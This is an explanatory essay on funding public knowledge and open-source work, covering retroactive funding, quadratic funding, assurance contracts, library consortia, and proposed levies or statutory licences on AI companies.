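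In one comparison, pneumococcal vaccination in poorer countries caught up with the global rate about five years faster than rotavirus vaccination, which had no such commitment. This is some evidence that the money helped, but the two vaccines may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were to manufacture.

Critics point out that the pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage development when donors made the pledge, so the commitment is better evidence that guaranteed payments can get factories built and vaccines delivered than that they can start new research. The companies were also large enough to pay for factories before the donors paid them, so the case is little evidence of whether such payments would work for a producer with no savings.

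### Rewarding work that has proved useful

With retroactive funding, the funder does not even have to describe the result in advance. People often agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. The largest experiment comes from Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply. Optimism depends on free software that many companies use and few pay for.

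In 2021 Optimism divided $1 million among 58 projects. About two dozen chosen voters decided the amounts by quadratic voting, in which each additional vote for the same project uses more voting credits than the last. The second round, in 2023, paid 195 projects a total of 10 million OP, the network's digital token. The third, which ended in January 2024, distributed 30 million OP, then worth roughly $100 million, among 501 projects. In that round, voters proposed an amount for each project they chose to assess. A project needed at least 17 ballots to receive anything, and its payment depended on the median proposal, so a single voter who favored it could do little to raise the payment.

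More than 600 projects had applied, and no voter could examine them all properly. A well-known project was more likely to reach 17 ballots than an obscure one that did equally useful work. Optimism responded by limiting each later round to one kind of contribution. In the fourth round, in 2024, voters chose weights for measures such as the number of users, and formulas used those weights to divide 10 million OP among 207 projects. The fifth gave 8 million OP to 79 projects that had worked on the network's core software. In 2025 Optimism moved to regular payments, and voters chose between formulas instead of judging individual projects.

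Formulas save time and treat obscure projects more fairly, but they reward whatever they measure. A formula based on transactions will favour a trading application over a good manual, and developers can generate transactions just to raise their score. The value of the payments was also unpredictable. OP fell from more than $3 in early 2024 to less than $1 by mid-2025, a serious problem for someone who has borrowed money to do the work.

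The amounts Optimism paid do not show how much new work resulted. The first recipients had finished their projects before they knew of any reward, so the money could increase output only by letting them continue or by leading others to expect similar rewards. Comparing recipients with other projects is misleading, because voters chose the more successful ones. A fairer test would compare projects that just reached the 17-ballot threshold in the third round with those that just missed it.

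Impact certificates are meant to help producers who cannot wait for a reward. The laboratory with the blood test could sell an investor a certificate that entitles its holder to any later payment for the work. If the investor pays $300,000, the laboratory can start without savings, and the investor bears the risk of failure. Investors who are good at spotting useful projects would make money, so the funder would in effect be paying them to choose projects. Christiano and Katja Grace tried buying certificates on a small scale in 2015.

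The investor has to believe that a funder will eventually pay. With a one-in-ten chance of success and certain payment, a $3 million reward is just enough. If the chance that a funder will pay for a successful test is only 50%, the reward has to be $6 million, which is more than the test is worth. A signed contract like the one for the pneumococcal vaccine would solve this, but the parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as success. Basic research is even harder to fund this way, because its main benefits may come after everyone involved has died.

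Certificates can also encourage harmful projects, because investors profit from successes but do not pay for damage to others. Suppose a project is equally likely to produce $4 million of benefit or $6 million of harm, for an average net harm of $1 million. If the funder pays $4 million for the good outcome and nothing for the bad one, the certificate is still worth an average of $2 million to an investor. The funder could refuse to reward projects that were reckless when they began, but it would then have to judge their chances of success and harm, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid.

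## Can users share the cost without being made to?

A grant or a prize needs a funder with money to spend. The users of a piece of knowledge could instead pool their money, each paying part of what it is worth to them, with no tax and no paywall. But they would face the same problem as Bob and Sally, who each did better by leaving the other to pay. Even so, some voluntary schemes have lasted for decades.

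### Why gifts fall short

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl show in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) that when donations are the only source of funding, self-interested people stop giving once another dollar of funding is worth no more than a dollar to any one of them. If 100 people value a dataset equally, that next dollar would be worth $100 to the group, but nobody would give it. The shortfall grows as more people benefit.

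Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in 1986 that a government may not be able to fix this by adding public money to the gifts. Suppose Anna gives $100 a year to the side-effects database, and the government then taxes her $20 and gives it to the database. If she cares only about how much money she has left and how much the database receives, she cuts her gift to $80, and both amounts stay the same. Economists call this crowding out. Every public dollar displaces a private one as long as the tax falls on donors and takes no more from each than they were giving. The government can raise the total by taxing people who give nothing, but Anna will then give somewhat less.

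Real donors are less calculating. James Andreoni argued in 1990 that people also get a "warm glow" from giving that they do not get from paying taxes. In a 2011 study of more than 8,000 American charities, Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that each dollar of government grants displaced about 75 cents of donations, mostly because charities with a grant put less effort into fundraising. Donors apparently responded more to being asked for money than to the charity's budget.

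### How Wikipedia gets by

Wikipedia has long said in its donation banners that about 2% of readers give, so nearly everyone free-rides. The site survives because it needs so little money per reader. The Wikimedia Foundation spent roughly $178 million in the year to June 2024, or about $23 for each of its 7.7 million donors.

The Foundation also has substantial reserves. The tax return of the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) shows that its net assets rose from $271.6 million to $296.6 million in the year to June 2025, enough to cover about 20 months of spending at the earlier rate. In 2022, volunteers on the English Wikipedia objected that the fundraising banners made its finances sound more desperate than they were. Asking for donations is also expensive. *How does the Wikimedia Foundation use donations to Wikipedia* (2025) reports that 11% of the budget goes to donor support.

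The German chapter, Wikimedia Deutschland, relies more on regular members. It had 116,537 in March 2026 and collected €6.9 million in membership fees in 2025, or about €60 each. Members may keep paying even if they start getting answers from a chatbot, but readers who stop visiting the site won't see the fundraising banner.

Donations to Wikipedia mostly pay for servers, engineers, lawyers and grants, while about 265,000 volunteers a month write and edit the articles. An opinion piece in The Signpost called on the Wikimedia Foundation to spend a quarter of donations on supporting these volunteers. If each of them worked five hours a month and their time was worth $20 an hour, they would be contributing about $318 million a year, far more than the donors give. Wikipedia's success is therefore weak evidence that donations could pay for an investigation or a drug trial, because strangers can't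 do that work in spare half-hours.

Smaller projects often can't raise even modest sums. OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up messy data, needs $140,000 to $160,000 a year for one general-purpose developer. According to its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026), the money then available was increasingly unlikely to cover this. Funders preferred narrowly defined technical work with milestones.

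### Pledges that count only if enough people make them

Some people don't contribute because they fear their money will be wasted if too few others give. An assurance contract removes that risk by collecting the pledges only if they reach a stated total. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way.

Suppose a dataset costs $3,000 and 1,000 people would each gain $5 from it. The organiser asks each person to pledge $4 and collects the pledges only if at least 750 people sign up. Each person's gain depends on how many of the other 999 pledge. The table also includes a version with a refund bonus, which the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998. If the campaign fails, the organiser pays each pledger a small sum, here $1.

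| Pledges from the other 999 | Gain from pledging | Gain from pledging, with a $1 bonus | Gain from not pledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 748 or fewer | $0 | $1 | $0 |
| Exactly 749 | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| 750 or more | $1 | $1 | $5 |

Without the bonus, nobody can lose by pledging, because the worst result is to gain nothing. But a pledge helps the person who makes it only if it is the 750th. If others reach the target anyway, the pledger has paid $4 for something they would have got for free. Pledging is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being the 750th is more than four times the chance that the others reach the target alone. If everyone is equally likely to pledge, this is true only when that likelihood is below about 38%. At that rate, the campaign would get around 375 pledges and almost certainly fail.

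There is also a gloomier possibility. If everybody expects the campaign to flop, nobody has a reason to bother pledging, and it flops.

The bonus solves this second problem. When failure looks certain, pledging earns $1 and staying out earns nothing, so people sign up. But the bonus doesn't stop free-riding when success looks likely. A pledger always ends up $1 ahead, while someone who stays out gets $5 if the others reach the target. Staying out is therefore better for anyone who thinks the chance of that is above 20%. If all 1,000 people reason this way and are equally likely to pledge, the campaign succeeds only about one time in five.

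The organiser could instead go ahead only if all 1,000 people pledge $3. With a bonus, pledging is then each person's best choice whatever the others do, because nobody can get the dataset without paying. But the campaign fails if one person doesn't pledge, perhaps because they are on holiday. Even if each person is 99% likely to pledge, the chance that all of them do is about one in 23,000.

Somebody also has to guarantee the bonus. If 749 people sign up, the organiser owes them $749 and has no dataset. Since 750 pledges of $4 cover only the dataset, the organiser would have to ask each person for more than $4 in order to be paid for taking that risk.

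In laboratory experiments that Tabarrok published with Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas in 2021, bonuses for early pledgers made campaigns more likely to succeed. The method suits a dataset that is useless until complete. Buterin and colleagues object that it can't fund public goods in general, because most become gradually more useful as spending rises. If 700 pledges would buy a dataset nearly as good, the 750th pledge makes little difference to the result.

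An assurance contract also doesn't protect donors from a bad dataset. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes a scheme for funding software in which each campaign is for a solution that a developer has already submitted, so backers know what they are paying for. This means the developer has to work before being paid, as with retroactive funding.

### Matching that rewards the number of donors

Many employers and foundations match donations dollar for dollar. Quadratic funding, which Buterin and colleagues proposed, varies the match so that projects with many donors get more. If c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts, the project receives

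F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A project that receives a hundred gifts of $1 gets $10,000 (100²) in total, of which $9,900 comes from a matching fund, while a project that receives one gift of $100 gets no match.

The match is large enough to offset the temptation to free-ride. When 100 people have each given $1, one more cent from any of them adds about a dollar to the project. A donor will give that cent if another dollar of funding is worth at least a cent to them. If all 100 people value the project equally, they stop giving when another dollar is worth one cent to each of them, or $1 in total. This meets Samuelson's condition for the right amount of spending. If they value the project differently, the individual amounts differ but still add up to a dollar.

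The formula does not specify a source for the $9,900. Because sponsors have limited budgets, Buterin and colleagues suggest mixing the formula with ordinary giving, for example at weights of 10% and 90%. The hundred $1 gifts then bring in $1,090. If the givers all valued the project equally, they would stop giving when another dollar was worth about $9 to the group, compared with $100 under ordinary giving alone. This is much better but still leaves the project short of money.

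The rule is easy to cheat. One person can open a hundred false accounts, give $1 from each to their own project, and collect $10,000 for the $100 they spent. Even under the 10% mixture, they would collect $1,090. Any platform that uses quadratic funding therefore has to check that its donors are different people.

Real people can also cheat. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyses pairs who agree to fund each other's projects. Suppose two developers have $100 each. If each gives it all to their own project, each project gets $100. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project gets (√50 + √50)², or $200. Either developer could break the deal and leave the other worse off, which discourages such deals among strangers but not among friends.

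### What happened at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, ran the largest trial of quadratic funding. According to Gitcoin's *GG24 is LIVE*, the platform had distributed more than $67 million to over 5,000 projects by late 2025. Not all of that money was distributed through quadratic funding. Companies and foundations supplied most of the matching money.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight volunteers who had managed funding rounds. Six complained that the method favoured the most popular projects, and one called it a "popularity contest". Donors did not have time to read hundreds of descriptions, so they gave to names they recognised, and developers could gain more from marketing than from improving their software.

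The original theory assumes that donors think only of their own benefit. Suppose one project would help two people and another would help one person who has fifty friends. If the friends donate out of loyalty, the second project gets most of the matching fund, although it does less good.

Miller and colleagues designed a replacement that matches gifts across groups instead of across individuals. Gitcoin grouped donors by the projects they supported. A hundred accounts that give only to one project fall into the same group, so they earn no match from one another. Round managers used the new rule, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of the 38 rounds after late 2023. All eight interviewees thought it divided the money better. But half worried that smaller rewards for rallying supporters would discourage people from taking part, and one noted that the rule penalises donors who independently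 reach the same good judgement. Weyl helped to invent both rules, and eight interviews is a small sample, but the frequent use of the new rule suggests that the complaints about the old one were real.

Participation then collapsed, according to figures from Luz (2025), in *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*:

| Round | Donors | Their donations | Matching money | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
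| October–November 2024 | 28,190 | $294,972 | $1,518,000 | 496 |
| April 2025 | 9,991 | $95,278 | $600,000 | 235 |
| October 2025 | 1,286 | $36,657 | $300,000 | 64 |

The later rounds covered fewer projects and offered less matching money, and the last one ran on a different platform, so these figures don't show that donors had lost faith in the method. Luz also blames donation fatigue and volatile markets. In every round, though, sponsors gave at least five times as much as donors. Quadratic funding at Gitcoin was mainly a way of deciding how to spend sponsors' money, with small gifts serving as votes.

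It is hard to tell how much useful software resulted. Open Source Observer studied 50 well-funded projects and found about seven full-time developers still at work for every $1 million in grants, but called such figures "likely an upper bound". These projects had won money in several rounds, so many would probably have kept developers anyway. Gitcoin reports that reviews of the October 2025 round found quadratic funding alone "insufficient" for reaching less visible infrastructure. In one part of the round, money clustered around analytics and other easily visible tools.

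In early 2026, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed ending Gitcoin's large general rounds, warning that continuing them could mean "a drift toward irrelevance". By the summer, Gitcoin was moving its funding from open-source software to local needs such as jobs, mutual aid and physical space (MathildaDV, *Q2 2026 Budget Report*, 2026). In July its voters approved a budget to build an app that points people to local businesses and events. Gitcoin still had a matching pool of about $10.2 million, planned a round for October, and intended to keep using quadratic funding outside cryptocurrency (Gitcoin, 2026). Quadratic funding has therefore survived at Gitcoin, but open-source developers can no longer count on it.

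Buterin, who also co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has become wary of calling such schemes "public goods funding". In *We should talk less about public goods funding* (2025), he complains that "public good" now often just means "project", and that commercial ventures with their own tokens use the label. He also mentions a common perception that such funding rewards what sounds good and favours insiders. He would rather talk about funding open source, which has had a settled definition for decades, so it is easier to check who qualifies. But plenty of open-source software is useless, and Buterin accepts that funders still have to work out which projects deserve support.

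### Journals that open if libraries keep paying

Institutions have pooled money more steadily than individuals. Under Subscribe to Open, a publisher asks libraries to renew their journal subscriptions as usual. If enough of them do, the publisher makes that year's volume free for everyone to read; otherwise, the paywall stays (ALPSP, 2023).

This works like Tabarrok's refund bonus, except that nobody has to fund the bonus. Suppose a subscription costs $1,000 and access is worth $1,500 to a library. A library that subscribes gains $500 whether or not the journal opens, because it gets access either way. A library that cancels gains $1,500 if the journal opens and nothing if it doesn't. A purely self-interested library should therefore cancel if it thinks the journal has more than a one-in-three chance of opening without its subscription.

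Libraries have mostly kept paying even when they had a good chance of getting access for free. Annual Reviews, the nonprofit publisher that developed the Subscribe to Open model, opened all its 2023 and 2024 volumes, and its readership grew two- to threefold, according to the University of Melbourne Library's *Annual Reviews*. Digital Scholarship's *What Have We Learned from Subscribe to Open?* reports that more than 180 journals had used the model by 2024. Knowledgespeak's *De Gruyter Brill confirms 124 journals publishing open access* (2026) reports that all 124 of the publisher's participating journals met their renewal thresholds for 2026, the sixth successful year in a row. The Royal Society opened its eight subscription journals the same year (Royal Society, 2026). These figures count journals that met a threshold, not libraries that renewed, so a publisher could have a perfect record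 while slowly losing subscribers.

Libraries stay partly for administrative reasons. A library may have a budget for subscriptions but none for gifts, and some state purchasing rules forbid donations. The Scholarly Kitchen (2019) explained that the offer counts as a subscription because it depends on subscribers taking part. Libraries also stay because some publishers offer benefits only to supporters, and because many librarians want open access to succeed. Longer contracts also help. For example, SURF (2025), which buys on behalf of Dutch universities, signed up to Annual Reviews' scheme for 2026 to 2028.

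Cancellations could still build up when budgets are tight, since librarians can see that the journal has been free for years. The model also needs existing subscribers, so it can't start a new journal or pay for a dataset that nobody has ever sold.

### Particle physics and arXiv

Particle physicists went further and turned most of their field's journals over to a common fund, SCOAP3, which CERN runs. Gentil-Beccot (2026) reports in *SCOAP3* that the fund has more than 3,000 partners in 47 countries and paid for 75,004 articles between 2014 and 2024, over 90% of those in the field. Authors pay nothing, and anyone can read the articles.

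When the fund started, publishers cut their subscription prices and libraries put the savings into the pool, so joining cost them nothing extra. A library could also keep the savings and still read the articles for free. Each country pays in proportion to the share of articles its researchers write over a two-year period (SCOAP3, 2025), so nobody has to estimate what the journals are worth to each country.

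The fund also bargains with publishers on everyone's behalf, and pays each one a fee per article up to a yearly maximum. With a fee of €1,000 and a maximum of €1 million, for instance, a journal would earn €800,000 for 800 articles but only €1 million for 1,200. Based on SCOAP3's published spending, the average cost was about €1,030 an article in the first three years and €1,180 in 2023 and 2024. Since 2025 the fund has also adjusted payments according to how well publishers do things like link articles to their data.

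SCOAP3 can tolerate some free-riding. In 2016, India produced 2.7% of the papers but was still outside the consortium, according to Science Chronicle (2016). On a budget of €10 million a year, its share would have been €270,000, which the other members could cover. The United States produced 24.3%, so its share of €2.4 million would have been much harder to replace.

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists also rely on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them. Cornell University housed it for years, but in 2026 it became an independent nonprofit. It costs about $6.7 million a year to run. More than 270 organisations pay membership fees of up to $10,000, according to Science. Even if 270 members each paid the maximum, their fees would cover only about 40% of the cost. The rest has come largely from Cornell, private foundations and government research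 grants.

Membership of arXiv is optional, and a university that pays nothing can use it as much as one that pays $10,000. In 2025 arXiv ran a deficit of $297,000, which Cornell covered on top of $819,000 of support in kind. Cornell then told Duncombe, writing in *Physics Today*, that it could not keep covering deficits. Independence from Cornell may bring in new money, since some organisations had been reluctant to give money to the university. But it also removes the backer that covered arXiv's deficits, and it is too early to tell whether members will pay more.

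### What keeps the payers paying

The institutional schemes have far fewer payers than Wikipedia, and the payers know one another. A few hundred libraries or a few dozen countries can notice who has dropped out, but a million readers cannot. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that this puts large groups at a disadvantage when each member gains only a little. The payers also meet again every year, so a library that cancels has to consider what the others will do next time.

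Having only a few users is not enough to ensure that they all share the cost if the others would still pay after one dropped out. The four AI companies, for example, each gain $600,000 a year from the free side-effects database. If they split the $1.5 million bill for updating it, each pays $375,000 and comes out $225,000 ahead. But if one leaves, the other three can pay $500,000 each and still come out $100,000 ahead, so the company that leaves can expect to keep getting the updates for free.

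The companies have a reason to stay only if they believe the owner will stop the updates when one of them leaves. Each would then lose $225,000 a year by leaving. Even if the owner took a year to react, a company that left would save $375,000 once and lose $225,000 in every later year, so it would stay if it expected to need the data for at least two more years. But an owner with three willing customers would be tempted to continue the updates.

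A Subscribe to Open publisher can credibly threaten to withhold access because it already has a paywall and a subscription business to fall back on. ArXiv and Wikipedia cannot single out people who don't pay. ArXiv relies on a few large backers, which makes it vulnerable when one of them runs short of money, while Wikipedia has so many readers that it can keep going even though almost all of them pay nothing. A threat to stop work is most effective when the knowledge needs constant upkeep, since a mathematician who has already published a proof has nothing left to withhold.

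## Should the law make AI companies pay into a common fund?

The four AI companies that rely on the side-effects database would all gain if they shared its cost, but each might gain more by leaving the others to pay. A law could remove that option by charging each company $375,000 through a statutory licence or a levy.

A statutory licence lets AI companies use copyrighted works without permission if they pay the copyright owners a fee set by law or by a regulator. A levy is a compulsory charge whose proceeds can go to anyone the law names. US copyright does not cover facts, so a statutory licence might earn the database's owner almost nothing, while a levy could cover the whole $1.5 million. A levy could also support libraries, public broadcasters and Wikipedia, whose editors have already licensed their work for free reuse.

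### Piano rolls and blank tapes

Statutory licences date back to at least 1909, when the US Congress let anyone make player-piano rolls of a song for two cents a copy, once the song's owner had allowed somebody else to do so. The fee stayed at two cents until 1978, by which time inflation had eroded most of its value.

Nobody could count the copies people taped at home, so in 1965 West Germany began charging the makers of recording equipment and passing the money to rightholders. Most EU countries now have such private-copying levies, on products like phones and memory cards. The European Commission estimated that by 2014 they were bringing in more than €600 million a year across 23 countries. France spends a quarter of its proceeds on festivals and other cultural projects rather than paying it to individual rightholders.

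These levies also charge people who copy nothing. In 2010 the EU's highest court ruled that Spain could not apply its levy indiscriminately to equipment that businesses bought for other purposes. People can also switch to technology that a levy doesn't cover. A 1992 American law put royalties on digital audio recorders but not on ordinary computers, and it raised little money once people copied music on computers. A levy on chatbot subscriptions could similarly miss free AI built into a search engine.

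### Peukert's comparison of four policies

*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), written for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, compares a statutory licence with three alternatives. The first is a copyright exception that would let AI companies train on everything without paying. The second is the same exception, but owners could opt out. The third is a licensing market, in which companies would have to negotiate permission.

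In Peukert's model, the most that any user would pay for AI is

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share that AI companies can use. Works go stale over time, and μ is the supply of new works as a fraction of what is needed to replace them, with a maximum of 1. The exponents γ and m describe how much missing works and missing updates matter, and Peukert sets them at 2.88 and 0.5. If owners withdraw 2% of works, A falls by almost 6%. If the supply of new works falls 21% short of what is needed, A falls by about 11%.

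The 21% figure comes from the photography site Unsplash. People whose pictures went into a dataset for commercial AI research then uploaded about 21% less than other contributors. Three more studies of stock-image sites found declines of similar size. The estimate of AI's value to users, about $97 billion a year beyond what they paid, comes from an American survey that offered people money to stop using it.

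Peukert adds up the gains to users, AI companies and creators, then subtracts the cost of extra creative work and of administration:

| Policy | Can AI companies use works without asking? | Are creators paid? | Total benefit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Yes | Yes, at a regulated rate | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | No | Yes, at a negotiated rate | $84.6 billion |
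| Free exception | Yes | No | $79.8 billion |
| Free exception with opt-out | Yes, unless the owner objects | No | $73.9 billion |

The statutory licence ranks first because it keeps all existing works available and pays for just enough new ones. A free exception pays for no new works, and neither does an opt-out, which also shrinks the existing stock. Under a licensing market, creators bargain for far more than they need to keep producing. They gain about $32 billion after costs, compared with almost nothing under the statutory licence, but users lose nearly $42 billion through higher prices.

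Peukert calls the best royalty modest. In the calibration, though, AI companies keep about $2.3 billion and pay about $2.4 billion, including the cost of collection, so the royalty takes roughly half of their revenue. The model's price formula shows who bears it:

price = A × (1 − κ) ÷ (1 − κ × r)

Here r is the royalty as a share of revenue, and κ measures competition, which Peukert sets at 0.988 out of 1. A royalty of half of revenue doubles the price from 1.2% of A to about 2.4%, which is still a tiny fraction of what AI is worth to most users.

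A real company would find such a royalty harder to pay, because the model gives AI companies no running costs. A company that spent 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing would lose money if it handed over half its revenue and could not raise prices. But Peukert assumed American AI revenue of only about $2.25 billion, based on a 2025 figure for OpenAI. If revenue were ten times higher, the same payment would take about a tenth of it.

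The weakest number is the estimated $2.2 billion cost of producing the missing creative work. Peukert starts from an estimate that producing a song cost $1.14 in 2011, or $1.64 after inflation. The calculation then appears to apply this price to a stock of works measured on the same scale as users' willingness to pay, so the result isn't based on a count of songs, articles or photographs. If the work cost ten times as much, the extra $20 billion would exceed the licence's $19 billion advantage over a free exception.

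Peukert says the figures are illustrations, not policy advice. Two of the conclusions depend less on them. First, paying for works that already exist cannot produce more of them, so the money should reward new work. Second, a royalty slightly above the right level does little harm, while one below it underpays creators, so a regulator who is unsure should set it a little high. This advice is reasonable if the regulator already has a rough idea of the right level.

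### How far does the European Parliament disagree?

Three months later, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which opposes letting AI companies obtain a global training licence "in exchange for a flat-rate payment". This phrase appears in a paragraph about past uses, and it does not quite describe Peukert's licence, under which payments would rise with revenue.

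The disagreement over consent is more serious. The Parliament wants to restore rightholders' bargaining power and keep them free to refuse AI companies and set their own price. Peukert would take away the right to refuse, and argues that reducing rightholders' bargaining power benefits society overall. An economist adding up everyone's gains would treat moving $32 billion from creators to users as neutral in itself. The Parliament treats copyright as a fundamental right, so in its view increasing the total gain does not justify overriding it.

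The European Parliament and Peukert both consider the present opt-out system inadequate, but the Parliament wants to make it work and Peukert wants to replace it. The Parliament prefers voluntary collective licences for each sector. It also asks the European Commission to consider making AI companies compensate news outlets when they demonstrably divert the outlets' traffic and revenue, and to examine whether online encyclopaedias, libraries and archives are sustainable. Those requests leave room for a levy, although the Parliament's resolution does not propose one.

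### India's mandatory licence

India's government has come closer to Peukert's approach. On 8 December 2025 its industry department published a committee's proposal called "One Nation One License One Payment". Under the proposal, AI developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and owners could not opt out. Developers would owe nothing until they launched a commercial product, according to the Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025).

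They would then pay a percentage of their global revenue, which a government-appointed committee would set and courts could review. A new nonprofit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and pass it to organisations representing each class of work. Creators would have to register their works to receive a share. *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, from the law firm blog BananaIP, explains that the duty to pay would also cover companies that had trained their systems before the law changed. Peukert's reasoning gives little support to charging for past training, except where the money helps creators produce something new.

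The technology industry association Nasscom, a member of the committee, dissented. It wanted companies to be free to train on lawfully accessed works without paying, and owners to have a right to opt out. The electronics and IT ministry supported the committee's plan.

The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, a law school centre, raised further problems in its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*. It objected that the plan assumes training infringes copyright, which no Indian court had decided. It also doubted that the money would encourage anyone to create, because millions of people might share it. For example, if ten million creators split $100 million equally, each would get $10.

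A Delhi High Court judge has since issued the first Indian decision on AI training and copyright, in a case brought by the news agency ANI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls it a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. The proposal has not become law. The committee had promised a second paper, on AI's outputs, by February 2026, but had not prepared one by October, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

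### Keller's levy

In *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), the European think tank Open Future welcomed India's decision to charge for commercial use instead of requiring permission to train, but objected that only rightholders would receive money. Its own proposal, set out in Keller's *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025), is a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. The proceeds would go to creators and rightholders, public service media, museums and archives, open content platforms, and publicly run AI systems.

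Keller developed the idea of a common fund in Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*. AI systems learn from professional writing, but also from out-of-copyright books, government data, open-access research and ordinary people's posts. It is rarely possible to trace an answer to everyone who contributed to it, so Keller would fund institutions that produce and preserve information instead of paying each person. Companies would pay when they sell an AI service. Research and open-source model development would be exempt.

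Alongside the levy, Keller would still let publishers set licence terms when an AI system looks up their articles to answer a question. He thinks copyright may work better than a levy for music and film. He would also send some of the levy money abroad, because many contributors live in countries with little influence over copyright policy.

The proposal is broad enough to fund useful work that markets neglect, but its list of recipients is very long. Public AI systems alone could use up the money. Peukert cites a projection that the most expensive training runs could cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. A fund meant to sustain knowledge could easily end up paying for computer chips, so the law would need to limit the share spent on them.

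### What would 1% raise?

Keller's article gives no rate for the levy. At the end of 2025, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion and Anthropic about $9 billion, so a 1% levy on both would raise about $290 million a year. A worldwide levy would now raise more, because both companies have grown since and other companies would also pay.

A 1% levy would cover the Wikimedia Foundation's yearly spending of about $178 million once the companies paying it earned a combined $17.8 billion. OpenAI alone had passed that level. If the levy raised $290 million, $112 million would be left over, more than 16 times arXiv's annual budget. Since donors already support Wikipedia, the fund could spend most of the money elsewhere.

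For creative work as a whole, a 1% levy would make much less difference. The same $290 million is about an eighth of the $2.2 billion needed for the United States alone under Peukert's calibration. The levy could support some libraries, open databases and neglected software, but it could not replace the income of the news and entertainment industries.

A single country would also raise much less. If a tenth of the $29 billion came from its residents, a 1% levy on local sales would bring in $29 million. India's proposal avoids this by charging a share of global revenue, but if ten countries each took 5%, AI companies would lose half their revenue.

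### Who would bear the cost?

AI companies would pass much of a levy on to their customers, as Peukert's model predicts. A 1% levy would raise the price of a $20 subscription to about $20.20 if the company passed on the whole charge. The extra 20 cents would deter few subscribers, and it is worth paying if the money keeps useful sources going. On the same assumption, a royalty of half of revenue would double the price to $40 and deter many more.

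Ordinary taxes could raise the same money from everyone who benefits from public knowledge, including people who never use AI, and that may well be fairer. The better argument for charging AI companies is that their answers take visitors and income away from sources. But a levy on revenue charges a company the same whether or not it sends readers to its sources. Chan's royalty for displaced visits would give companies a reason to send more readers, though displaced visits are much harder to measure than revenue.

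A levy on revenue could also hurt small developers, because they would owe it even when they lose money. A start-up that earns $5 million and spends $6 million would owe $50,000 at 1%. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation criticised India's plan for having no minimum threshold. If each company's first $20 million of revenue were exempt, the start-up would pay nothing and the fund would lose only $200,000 from OpenAI.

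Exempting open-source development is trickier. If the law charges everyone who sells an AI service, a large company cannot avoid the levy by building its service on an open model. But a bank that runs the same model on its own computers sells no AI service and pays nothing. The more organisations do this, the less the levy will raise.

### Could companies simply leave?

The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation warned that developers would move their training out of India to escape the licence and still sell the product there. This is a good objection to any charge that depends on where training happens, but a levy on sales to local customers largely avoids it. Many countries require foreign companies to charge sales tax on the same basis. The European Parliament goes further and wants to bar AI models from the EU market if they do not respect EU copyright law, wherever they were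 trained. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) likewise proposes making compulsory payment a condition of access to the British market.

A company can still threaten to withdraw a service. When Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring large platforms to pay for news, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could avoid paying by dropping news because the charge depended on carrying it. A levy on all AI sales gives a company no such reason to drop a source, since it would owe the same amount either way.

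Foreign governments may also retaliate. In 2025 Canada abandoned a tax on digital services after the United States broke off trade talks over it. Most large AI companies are American, so a levy elsewhere could provoke the same response. Several countries acting together would be harder to pressure, though they would have to agree on a rate first.

### Can creators still say no?

Under India's plan, a novelist could not refuse to let AI companies use her books, even if she objected to it at any price. Peukert argues that people who withhold their work ignore how this harms everyone else, since it may leave AI with a less representative picture of the world. This is a fair worry if an encyclopaedia or a whole language disappears from the training data, but one missing novel would probably not do much damage.

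A compulsory licence may also fail to achieve its aim. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation pointed out that the Indian licence covers only works that developers can access lawfully, so owners who dislike it might put their work behind paywalls. The public would then lose access as well.

A levy avoids most of this conflict because it doesn't have to change anyone's copyright. Open Future's *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright* proposes combining a levy with a right for individual creators to opt out of training. A company would owe the levy however many people opted out, so opting out would not reduce the money for libraries or Wikipedia. It might still make the AI worse, but accepting a few opt-outs seems reasonable if it lets people decide how others use their work.

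### Who would control the money?

Once a fund exists, AI companies will lobby for a low rate and rightholders for a high one. Users will probably lobby least, because they are a large group and each has little at stake. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation complained that developers and rightholders would have too few seats on India's rate-setting committee. Giving them more seats would bring in useful knowledge, but it could also let them agree on a rate that users end up paying. Peukert's independent authority, which would have to consider users as well, is a better model if governments don't interfere with it.

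Governments may not maintain funding for rightholders and libraries. In 2012 Spain replaced its private-copying levy with a payment from the state budget, and rightholders' income from it fell from about €115 million a year to €5 million. Spain brought the levy back in 2017 after losing in court. Governments can also cut existing grants when levy money arrives. If a library receives $1 million from the fund and loses $1 million of its public grant, the levy saves the treasury $1 million without increasing the library's budget.

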